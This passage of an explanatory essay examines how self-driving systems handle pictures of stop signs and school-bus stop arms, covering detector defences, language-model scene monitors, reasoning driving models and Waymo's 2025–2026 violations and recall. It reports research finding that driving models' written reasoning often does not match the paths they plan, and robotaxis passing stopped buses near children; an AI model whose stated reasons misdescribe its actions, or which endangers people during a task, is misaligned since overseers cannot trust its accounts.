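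Without this check, seven ordinary detectors accepted between 71% and 100% of the pictures as real. With it, 2.4% were accepted, at a threshold that rejected no real objects. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 42 pictures, in which case 2.4% is one picture and the true rate could be above 10%. Levy and colleagues also seem to have used the test results to choose that threshold. At the standard threshold, the software rejected all the pictures, but it also rejected about 3% of the real objects, or more than 50 people, animals and vehicles.

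Its performance also depended on its training data. When trained only on people, it let through 25% of the pictures of vehicles and animals at a threshold that kept every real vehicle and animal.

The study didn't test signs. The method could probably catch a sign on a billboard, but a sign held by a crossing guard moves with the guard's body, much as a print moves with a shirt. Waiting for a second frame and processing it takes about 220 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 3 metres in that time. The delay matters little for a sign 30 metres away but more for a child stepping into the road.

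### A committee of four networks

Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University designed a defence for signs in 2020. GhostBusters, as they call it, uses four small neural networks, and a fifth combines their outputs:

- The light network checks whether the sign is unusually bright for its surroundings.
- The surface network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
- The context network sees the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
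- The depth network looks at how different parts of the image move between frames.

They trained it on images of real signs from night drives and of false signs projected onto nine surfaces. In the test it caught 99.4% of the false signs without rejecting any real ones, while a single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Adding it to seven existing sign detectors cut the share of false signs they accepted from an average of about 90% to less than 1%. It takes only about 1.2 milliseconds per sign.

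These results are excellent, but a projection is easier to recognize as fake than a printed sign. A projection glows and the wall behind it shows through, which isn't true of ink on a billboard in daylight. The depth network is also less useful for signs, because both the real ones and the copies are flat. A detector would therefore have to tell them apart mostly by context.

A context check would probably reject a stop sign in an advertisement, but it might also reject a real one that a worker is holding halfway along a motorway. Detectors already make this error when they rely too much on location. The test images seem to come from the same drives as the training images, so performance on new streets could be worse.

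### What a map adds

A car can check the signs it detects against a map of known signs. If it detects a stop sign where the map has none, that is a reason to doubt the detection. The map can also record which road a sign faces, so the car can ignore signs meant for a side street.

How strong that reason is depends on how many real signs are missing from the map. Suppose a fleet's detectors report a million stop signs:

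| What the camera saw | Reports | On the map? |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent sign | 995,000 | yes |
| A new, temporary or handheld sign | 4,000 | no |
| A picture or another false detection | 1,000 | no |

In this invented example, a car that obeys only signs on the map avoids 1,000 needless stops but drives past 4,000 real signs, so 80% of the apparent signs that aren't on the map are real. The rule would make sense only if pictures of signs were much more common than temporary signs, or if the car had some other way to recognize temporary ones.

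Maps are more useful for signs that the camera misses. If leaves hide a permanent stop sign, a car can still stop at the sign's position on the map. Someone has to keep the map current, because an outdated entry can make a car stop for a sign that is no longer there.

A company can also mark known false signs on its maps. Once it had confirmed that Weedman's car was braking for a billboard, it could mark that spot for all its other cars. This works for billboards that stay in place, but not for signs printed on shirts or the sides of buses.

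### Why Waymo's cars still stopped for a shirt

Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar and detailed maps but still stopped for Carr's T-shirt, so having both isn't enough to prevent such stops. Carr's trials don't show that the lidar or the maps failed, because nobody outside the company knows how the software combined their information.

The cars may have measured everything correctly. Lidar would show a person at the roadside and the map would show no stop sign there, but the same would be true of a crossing guard with a handheld sign. A stop sign printed on a shirt is somewhat smaller than most handheld signs, but a car that ignored small signs on people would risk ignoring a guard who is farther away or partly hidden. The guard's uniform, an outstretched arm and children waiting to cross are better clues, but a car can use them only if its software relates them to the sign.

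## Can models that reason about the whole scene do better?

To relate a stop sign to a guard's uniform or a billboard's frame, a model needs general knowledge, such as the fact that advertisements don't direct traffic. Language models and vision-language models learn much of this from the web. Engineers can use such a model as a monitor that warns when the car's usual software may misjudge a scene, or they can use it to drive the car.

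### A language model that reads a list of objects

In 2023, *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* tested a monitor on the simulated car that obeyed every stop sign and traffic light YOLOv8 detected. Stop signs on billboards and traffic lights on trucks made this car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of a junction or a motorway. Twice a second, the monitor went through three steps:

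1. OWL-ViT, the open-vocabulary detector, searched the camera image for a long list of phrases and returned the ones it found, such as "image of a stop sign on a billboard".
2. A prompt asked text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model, four questions about each object: whether it is common, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The prompt included a worked example in which a car might mistake a pedestrian's green balloon for a green light.
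3. The language model classed the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

The researchers compared this monitor with two ordinary out-of-distribution detectors. One estimates how unsure the object detector is, and the other measures how far the image's features are from those of ordinary drives. The false-alarm columns cover the parts of the same drives with no billboard or truck in view:

| Monitor | Billboards flagged | False alarms on those drives | Trucks with lights flagged | False alarms on those drives |
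|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 14% | 84% | 20% |
| Uncertainty | 13% | 11% | 63% | 3% |
| Novelty | 31% | 30% | 47% | 23% |

The language model was clearly better on billboards. The uncertainty and novelty monitors both missed most of them, even though the uncertainty monitor raised almost as many false alarms as the language model and the novelty monitor raised twice as many. But there were only 16 billboards, so the language model's true detection rate could be as low as about 70%.

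The result for trucks is less clear. On ordinary drives, the language model raised false alarms on 9% of observations in the stop-sign scenes and 46% in the traffic-light scenes. The researchers had set the other two monitors to raise false alarms on about 5% of observations on those drives. If they had allowed the uncertainty monitor as many false alarms as the language model, it would have caught more than 63% of the trucks.

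Most of the language model's errors came from the object lists. With perfect descriptions from the simulator, it caught every case, and false alarms in ordinary traffic-light scenes fell from 46% to 15%. The language model also misread vague phrases, taking "house on the sidewalk" to mean that a house was standing on the pavement.

Its answers were also unstable. It called a stop sign on a billboard normal because a car should be able to obey stop signs, and in another scene it warned about a building beside the road. Both answers flipped when the researchers reordered the list of objects for each scene.

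The list of phrases made the language model's task much easier. The researchers already knew about the Tesla incidents and had included phrases for objects on billboards, so the language model only had to work out that a car might obey a picture of a stop sign, not that the sign was a picture. If the list has no phrase for printed clothing, a stop sign on a T-shirt may appear only as "stop sign", and the language model would have no information suggesting that it isn't a real sign.

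### Does a warning predict a failure?

The language model was very poor at identifying the object detector's errors. It raised an alarm on 9% of the observations with an error and 42% of those without one. The uncertainty monitor detected 80% of the errors, with a similar rate of false alarms. A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor and would have to handle false alarms from both.

A machine may handle a scene well even if it looks confusing to a person. The same study tested a robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls, with an extra object on the table that resembled a block or a bowl. Human judges called all 250 of these scenes confusing, and the language model flagged 216 of them. The arm failed in 113 of the 216 flagged scenes (52%) and in 23 of the other 34 (68%). The flags matched what people found confusing but didn't predict when the arm would fail, because the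 language model had no information about how the arm worked.

### GPT-4o and the school-bus billboard

Ronecker and colleagues later gave camera images from the same kind of simulated scenes directly to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The prompt contained the same four questions and the same green balloon example. They compared GPT-4o with several versions of their own monitor, which looks for image features that don't appear in ordinary drives. The best version outlines each object, averages the features inside the outline, and ignores very small areas.

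| Type of scene | GPT-4o: frames flagged | GPT-4o: false alarms | Best embedding monitor: frames flagged | Best embedding monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs on billboards | 12% | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| Traffic lights on trucks | 30% | 6% | 54% | 17% |
| Strange objects, such as an elephant | 62% | 8% | 37% | 18% |

GPT-4o's much lower score can't be compared directly with that of the 2023 monitor, which caught 94% of the billboards, because the two studies count hits differently. The 2023 study counted a billboard as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any time while it was in view. Ronecker and colleagues scored every frame separately. If a monitor flags a billboard in two of the 20 frames that show it, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

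At 12% per frame, GPT-4o would catch about 72% of the billboards that stay in view for ten frames if its answers were independent between frames. They are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower. The 2023 monitor also had OWL-ViT's phrases to work from, while GPT-4o had to find the billboard in the image on its own.

GPT-4o may also have been right about the billboard. In one reply it described the billboard as an important safety reminder that doesn't directly affect how the car operates, and a sensible human driver would agree. That reply counts as a miss for a monitor. But the billboard is dangerous only to a car whose software obeys pictures of stop signs, and the prompt didn't tell GPT-4o that it was monitoring such a car.

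Some of its successes were also accidental. It flagged one truck carrying traffic lights because the truck appeared badly aligned with the road, and its output mentioned the lights only to note that their colour was unclear. A better test of scene understanding, which neither study ran, would be to ask directly whether each visible stop sign or traffic light applies to the car.

Both language models are now old, so these results don't show what models from 2026 could do. The newer studies below test recent models on rare driving scenes, but their main results don't cover pictures of stop signs separately.

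### Driving models that reason in words

Several companies now build vision-language-action models, which extend vision-language models to driving. These models take in images of the road, generate a short explanation of what the car should do, and then produce a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which also appeared in the tests of rare and generated data, are among the best known.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. Its largest part, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, generates text that links a decision to something visible, such as slowing down because a lane is closed ahead. A second network then produces a path of 64 points, one for every tenth of a second.

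The explanations in the training data had to name a specific cause and decision. Many earlier datasets gave vague advice, such as to be cautious, or explained a decision by events that hadn't happened yet. After training the model on the more specific explanations, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the model's own explanations and make its path agree with them.

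NVIDIA reports that the model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These are the developer's own results, and they don't show whether the improvement came from writing explanations while driving or from training on them.

Newer versions are much larger. Alpamayo 2 Super uses a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Awan (2026) reported on Alpamayo 2 Super in August in *Nvidia advances autonomous driving with Alpamayo 2 Super*.

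### Training on explanations of rare scenes

Motional, a robotaxi developer, has published a dataset that helps to separate these effects. Kannan (2026) says in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that Motional selected the dataset's 20,000 clips from 10,000 hours of human driving. The clips include roadworks, debris, animals, emergency vehicles and pedestrians who behave unexpectedly.

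The clips in *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) come with three kinds of explanation. Spatial labels describe where things are and how they move. Decision labels explain what the driver did. Counterfactual labels rate other things the driver could have done as safe, unsafe or merely worse than necessary. Google's Gemini models drafted most of the explanations, and people checked and corrected them.

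They trained a fairly small model, nuVLA, with different sets of labels and scored its planned path over five seconds as

score = C × D × (0.3P + 0.2K + 0.5H),

where C stands for avoiding collisions, D for staying on the drivable area, P for progress, K for comfort and H for similarity to the human driver's path. A car that stopped needlessly would lose points for both progress and similarity, so a phantom stop would at least lower the score for the clip in which it happened.

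| Model | Training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none on this dataset | 50.5 |
| nuVLA | another driving dataset, NAVSIM | 52.6 |
| nuVLA | nuReasoning clips, paths only | 65.0 |
| nuVLA | the same clips with decision labels | 70.9 |
| nuVLA | the same clips with all three kinds of label | 73.1 |

Adding explanations to the training data raised the score by 8.1 points without any new clips or changes to the network. The model didn't write explanations during this test, so the gain came entirely from training.

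Huang and colleagues also trained a version that writes its reasoning before planning a path. It scored 70.2, slightly below the 70.9 of the matching version without this step, and took 1,712 milliseconds instead of 202.

The choice of clips mattered too. When the researchers limited roadworks to 20% of the training clips, the full model's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. That drop is over half the gain from the explanations, although the limit also reduced the total amount of training data.

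Another test asked models to judge the risk of alternative actions, which is close to asking whether the car should brake for a particular sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 38% of these questions correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, improved from 45% to 82% after training on nuReasoning. General knowledge from the web was evidently not enough to match the annotators' answers, though some of the improvement may come from learning how the annotators applied the three ratings.

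Motional kept a clip in the dataset only if something unusual changed what the driver did, such as making the driver brake or change lanes. A driver who correctly ignores a stop sign on a billboard just drives on, so that clip would probably be left out. A model trained on the dataset therefore has few examples to learn from in which the right response to something unusual is to ignore it.

### Do the models follow their own reasoning?

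*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) tests models on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual scenes such as accidents, road closures and bad weather. It compares each planned path with several reference paths and scores it from 0 to 10. A path close to the expert's gets up to 10, one at the wrong speed up to 7, a reasonable one that ignores the navigation instruction up to 4, and a crash 0.

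They also removed the written or internal reasoning from four of the models:

| Model | Reasons before acting | Score | Score with reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | no | 3.29 | |
| DMAD | no | 3.52 | |
| AutoVLA | yes | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | yes | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | yes | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | yes | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | yes | 4.05 | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | yes | 4.18 | |

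Reasoning models got the best scores, and Wagner and colleagues conclude that such models generalize better to rare scenes. But AutoVLA, also a reasoning model, did worse than both UniAD and DMAD. The models also differ in size and training data, and removing the reasoning hardly changed the scores. The text that Alpamayo 2 writes before acting is therefore probably not what makes it better than UniAD.

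The written reasons often didn't match the planned path either. The researchers compared four steering and acceleration actions in each explanation with the path. For Alpamayo 2, all four matched in only 14% of scenes. That test is strict because one mismatch is enough to fail, but on average only 56% of the model's stated actions matched.

Alpamayo's design helps to explain this. The network that produces the path has access to the image features as well as the written reasoning (*VLADriveBench*, 2026), so it can plan from the images and largely ignore the text. When Wagner and colleagues made Alpamayo's explanations so random that they were nonsense, its paths remained mostly sensible.

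For most models, the written plan was better than the path. A simple motion model that carried out the stated actions raised the scores of eight of the ten models tested. It lowered the scores of both Alpamayo models by almost 0.4, but that may partly reflect how crude the motion model is, because even the human expert's actions scored only 5.93 after passing through it.

A model's explanation is useful evidence for anyone investigating a phantom stop, but it doesn't establish why the car stopped. The model could write that a stop sign is part of an advertisement and brake anyway, or give a convincing reason for stopping that had little influence on the car's path.

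### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

A general vision-language model may have learned from web data to recognize geese, ships and police officers, but it hasn't learned to drive. Training it further on driving data can erase some of what it learned before. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang et al., April 2026) measures how much is lost.

To find rare scenes, they scored each thing in an image by its rarity,

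r = log((N + α) / (n + α)),

where N is the number of images in the collection, n is the number that contain the thing, and α is a small constant that limits the effect of extremely rare terms. They added up the scores in each image, with an adjustment so that crowded scenes didn't win just by containing many objects. People then reviewed about 2,500 of the highest-scoring images and kept 1,000.

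Each model was asked to name the noteworthy objects in each image. It earned one point for an object it identified clearly and half a point for one it identified vaguely. The model's recall is its average score. Dividing its recall after fine-tuning by its recall before gives the share of knowledge it kept.

Published driving models kept between about 30% and 74% of the recall of the models they started from. RecogDrive-8B kept the most, but its recall still fell from 55.2% to 41.3%. In one example, it missed rocks and kerbs that the original model had recognized, and planned an unsafe path.

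Mao and colleagues then compared ways of fine-tuning the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Version | Recall of rare objects | Share of recall kept | Score on traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.8% | 100% | 28.7 |
| All of its numbers retrained | 23.6% | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| One small trainable add-on (LoRA) | 23.8% | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Drive Expert Adapter | 29.0% | 79.0% | 41.0 |

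Their remedy, the Drive Expert Adapter, leaves the original network unchanged and adds several small groups of trainable numbers, each suited to different conditions, such as busy junctions or bad weather. A selector picks which groups to use for the current scene. The adapter also learns short sets of numbers that it places before a question to indicate the type of task.

The adapter produced better answers about traffic than full retraining and caused less forgetting, but the adapted model still recognized fewer rare objects than the original. A car might identify strange objects better by running an unmodified copy of the original model alongside the driving model, if its computer could handle both.

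Mao and colleagues also argue that varied driving data reduces forgetting, but their results are mixed. With the adapter, the same model kept 79.0% of its recall with their dataset from 15 sources and 76.0% with an older one from eight. After full retraining, it kept 64.3% with the newer dataset and 68.4% with the older one.

Some of the measured forgetting may be a change in what models mention. Driving datasets train a model to mention the few things that affect the next decision, so it may leave out a roadside goose that it still recognizes. Asking about each object directly would help distinguish forgetting from omission. The test also covers rare objects more than rare combinations, so it can't show whether fine-tuned models forget that road signs pictured on billboards don't apply.

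### Delay

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 24 metres in the 1,712 milliseconds nuVLA takes to reason and plan, compared with 3 metres in 202 milliseconds. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds in road tests, or 1.4 metres. The models, hardware and length of the reasoning differ, so the figures don't show which design is faster.

Writing out the reasoning takes most of the time. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes 78.5% of the running time of the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1 to producing tokens one at a time. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* presents Alpamayo as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car, which would reduce the delay. But Feldman's argument about compression suggests that the smaller models would lose the teacher's knowledge of rare things first.

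A slow model can still be useful for some signs. A car at 50 km/h takes almost nine seconds to reach a billboard 120 metres away, so the model has several seconds to reason. The same car reaches a pedestrian in a stop-sign T-shirt 12 metres away in less than one second. In that case, faster software has to make the first decision, and it should probably brake for the pedestrian whatever is on the shirt.

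### Invented objects and false alarms

General models also report things that aren't there, as OWL-ViT did with billboards and GPT-5 did in the ORIC tests. This complicates Wagner and colleagues' case for making models act on their reasoning. A model is easier to check when its path follows its explanation, but an invented object in the explanation then has more influence on the car. Alpamayo's path is only loosely connected to its explanations, which makes them less trustworthy but also keeps some of their errors from affecting the car.

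False alarms are a serious problem for a monitor that checks every frame. Suppose a car makes a million observations of ordinary traffic lights and 100 of traffic lights on trucks. The 2023 monitor, with its 46% false-alarm rate, would raise 460,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. GPT-4o's 6% rate would still produce 60,000 false alarms, too many for a car to stop or call for help each time.

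Using the model only when there is some reason for doubt would work much better. In the earlier example with a map, the cameras reported 5,000 stop signs that weren't on the map, of which 4,000 were real and 1,000 were pictures or other false detections. Suppose a reasoning model rejects 90% of the false ones but also 5% of the real ones. The cars would avoid 900 needless stops and miss 200 real signs, compared with the 4,000 they would miss by trusting the map alone.

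That is a large improvement, but it may still not be safe enough. If missing a sign does 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, the model does more good than harm only if it wrongly rejects fewer than 18 of the 4,000 real signs, or about 0.45%. None of these studies measures how often a model mistakes a real sign for one that doesn't apply, which an engineer would need to know.

### Is this a better design or more data?

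A language model that recognizes a problem with a billboard learned about billboards from text on the web, so its success depends on data as well as on the design that connects it to the car's detector. On KITScenes LongTail, the general-purpose models GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash planned better than UniAD, which was built for driving. This supports the argument that very broad data helps with rare cases, although the two models are also newer and probably far larger than UniAD.

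The nuReasoning experiments give a more direct answer because they keep the network the same and change the training data. Replacing NAVSIM with nuReasoning's rare scenes raised the score on those scenes by 12.4 points, and adding explanations raised it by another 8.1. Part of the first gain may come from training and testing on recordings from the same cars.

The explanations also add information that more hours of recorded driving would not, such as why a driver slowed down. Gemini drafted many of the explanations, so training on them probably also gives the smaller model some of what Gemini learned from the web.

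Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence that design matters. With the same original model and driving data, fine-tuning through an adapter raised recall of rare objects from 23.6% to 29.0%. The adapter preserved more of what the model had already learned and added no new source of knowledge about rare objects. The benefit of web data therefore depends on a design that doesn't erase what the model learned from it.

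Proponents of scaling can therefore count these models as a success, since the scaling hypothesis, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe it, includes adapting a general vision-language model to driving. Researchers could measure how much web training contributes by training two copies of nuVLA on the same clips, one starting from a web-trained model and the other from random weights. Huang and colleagues' main experiments don't include that comparison.

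## What happened when robotaxis met the stop arms of school buses?

American school buses carry a stop sign on a folding arm. When children get on or off, the driver swings the arm out and switches on flashing red lights. A car at an ordinary stop sign may drive on once it has stopped and the way is clear, but a car at a stop arm has to wait until the driver folds the arm away.

Starting in 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses with their stop arms extended. Waymo tried to fix this with new software and specially collected data, so the case is a real-world test of whether targeted fixes work, although the company has published few results.

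### The first reports

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. The car came from a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side of the bus.

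Austin has better records because its school district put cameras on all 519 buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November 2025, the district wrote to Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

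The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

### Waymo's explanation

Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes the fault as a sequence:

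1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. Its software wrongly concluded that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. A feature that keeps the car out of the way of such vehicles made it drive on while the arm was still out.

Waymo traced the school bus fault to a software release of 20 August, widely used from mid-September, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. By then Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that it drove most of them with other versions of the software, so they are weak evidence about the one then in use.

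Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed new software on all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The new version stops the cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. It also contains "other enhancements" for school buses. Waymo doesn't describe these or say whether its engineers wrote a new rule, retrained a network or added training data.

### What the explanation leaves out

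The fault Waymo describes can't account for every violation. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, three months before the release Waymo blames.

Koopman also says the explanation doesn't fit the videos. In many of them the car never visibly stopped or slowed, and in at least one it stopped only when it was almost past the bus. When cars did stop and then drive on, they generally weren't moving aside to let the bus through. The bus couldn't have left anyway, since its driver first has to close the door and switch off the signals.

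Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all. A car that stops and then drives on has probably detected the arm or the lights but misjudged how long they apply. Several different faults could produce these violations, and each needs a different repair:

| What may have gone wrong | What the car would do | What could repair it |
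|---|---|---|
| It doesn't detect the arm or the lights | drive past without slowing | more varied pictures of buses |
| It applies the rule for a sign on a post | stop briefly, then drive on | a separate class or rule for stop arms |
| Another goal outweighs waiting | stop or slow, then drive on | a change in priorities |
| It can't tell whether the signals are on | wait, ask a person, then follow the answer | better detection or better-trained staff |

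The Atlanta video fits the second and third rows equally well, and the third is Waymo's explanation. If the cars always applied the rule for an ordinary sign, they would pass nearly every stopped bus they met, and 19 violations in about three months seems too few for that. But nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped buses its cars met in Austin.

### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The case in the last row of the table happened on 12 January 2026, after both the fix and the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

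An empty Waymo approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided street in Austin. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the arms still out.

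In this case, the car acted correctly until a human assistant answered its question incorrectly. The software's detection had been uncertain enough to trigger that question even in daylight, so the detector may also need improving. But more pictures of stop arms wouldn't by themselves prevent an assistant from making the same mistake, and neither would new driving software that still followed the assistant's answer.

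Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was stopped. The NTSB doesn't say why the assistant gave that answer or whether the passing traffic influenced it. The agency hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

It makes sense for a car to ask for help when it is unsure, but here that works only if the assistant can see the signals clearly and knows the local law. A safer design might keep the car waiting whenever its cameras show a possible stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

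### Four hours with seven buses

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the use of the district's buses and parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session. A Waymo spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that the company had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

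Waymo targeted its data collection at real buses of known types instead of waiting for its fleet to encounter them. It would have had little need to record light patterns if the only fault had been that its cars gave too much weight to getting out of the way, so it probably also suspected that they sometimes misread the signals.

Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards. FOX 7 Austin lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. In the 19 December video, the car appears to slow down without stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

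The December violations probably came too soon for the new data to have had any effect, so they don't show that the data was useless. Engineers have to label new recordings, train on them and test the result before installing it in the cars. Even the November fix, which Waymo treated as urgent, took from 30 October to 17 November to approve and install everywhere. Waymo hasn't disclosed when, or whether, it used the new data in a release.

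The session was also limited as a source of training data. Its four hours of video contain hundreds of thousands of frames but show only seven buses in one parking lot. The cars also need to recognize stop arms on busy streets, from side roads and in the dark. The wildlife-camera classifier did worse at new locations, which suggests that taking more pictures in one place doesn't make up for a lack of variety in locations.

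### Did the violations become less frequent?

The district's running total gives a rough answer for Austin. The last figure comes from The Texas Tribune (2026), which reported 25 tickets since August:

| Date | Violations in Austin so far | What Waymo had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | installed the new software on every car |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 | |
| 14 January 2026 | 24 | filed the recall and recorded the seven buses |
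| Early March 2026 | 25 | |

Five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November and some of those cars may not have had them yet.

The later violations are harder to dismiss. The NTSB lists one on 14 January, which would bring the total to 25, including six in the eight weeks after the fix. Excluding about three weeks of school holidays, the rate after the fix was a little over one a week, compared with 1.5 before it. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

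If the violation of 14 January was the 25th, Austin then issued no more tickets for about seven weeks. At an average rate of one ticket a week, a gap that long would occur by chance only about one time in 1,000. Something probably improved in January, but the cause could have been a new release, the data from the seven buses, better instructions for remote assistants or routes that avoided buses.

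Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". He contrasted them with human drivers, about 98% of whom didn't get a second ticket in the first semester. But most drivers don't get even one such ticket in a semester, so most of those who had one would avoid a second even if they had learned nothing. Waymo's cars, by contrast, all run the same software, so their tickets add up as if one driver were on the road in 200 places at once.

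### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. The agency's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

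Both statements can be true, because a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby, while NHTSA also counts incidents without citations. Waymo's first known case was one of these. On 22 September 2025 one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, and the company found the incident through its own monitoring. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

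NHTSA must be counting many Waymo school bus incidents that haven't been made public, because it says most came after the fix, and only about nine of the 34 known incidents did. By late November 2025, the known total was 25, with 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Austin then added six, and Atlanta's total had risen to nine by late January, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The agency's filing marks its total and the number reported by the manufacturer as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

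Even if the total were known, a majority of incidents coming after the fix wouldn't show that it failed, because the period after it is much longer. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the nine weeks between mid-September and the fix and 60 afterwards. If the 60 were spread over 36 school weeks, the rate fell from 4.4 a week to 1.7. If all 60 happened in the 12 school weeks before March, the rate rose to 5 a week and then dropped to zero. Waymo also expanded to more cities in 2026, so its cars probably met more buses each week.

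### Are the cars better or worse than human drivers?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in December 2025 that the November software had made the cars "better than human drivers" around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The company's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give those rates or the rate for Waymo's cars.

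Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion with a rough calculation. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. Human drivers committed about 7,000 violations in an area with some 700,000 residents, which he treats as a rate of about 1%.

He calculated the rates per car rather than per encounter with a stopped bus. A robotaxi can drive for most of the day, while a private car is usually parked. If each robotaxi met 12 times as many stopped buses as a private car, the two rates per bus would be the same. His calculation makes it hard to accept Peña's claim without evidence, but it doesn't establish that robotaxis are worse.

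Peña also told CBS News that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). That figure would help us calculate how often the cars improperly pass school buses if it counted only stopped buses with their signals on, but Peña didn't say what counts as an encounter.

### Could Waymo have kept its cars away from buses?

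Koopman argues that Waymo should have stopped operating near school buses until it could prove it had solved the problem. Waymo could have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to work) by suspending service during the hours the district named, or by avoiding bus routes and scheduled stops at those times. Koopman adds that Austin's district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

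Like a map of temporary signs, this would show the car where to expect a stop arm before its camera detects one. It wouldn't cover a bus that was late or on a detour, and the cars would still need to recognize stop arms. But it would have reduced the risk to children immediately, before engineers knew whether the cause was a missing example, a wrong rule or a remote assistant.

### What would separate data from design

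In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) sent Waymo questions whose answers could settle much of this. It asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, when and why Waymo made each relevant change, and what results its tests had produced. It also asked for the criteria the software and remote assistants use to decide when a car may pass a stopped bus.

Waymo could use the recordings behind those answers to replay the same bus encounters through the August software, the November fix and a version trained on the data from the seven buses. The data would explain the improvement if only the last version waited for the arm to fold, while the change in priorities would explain it if the November version already waited each time. Waymo hasn't published such a comparison, so we can't tell whether either one caused the drop in Austin's tickets.
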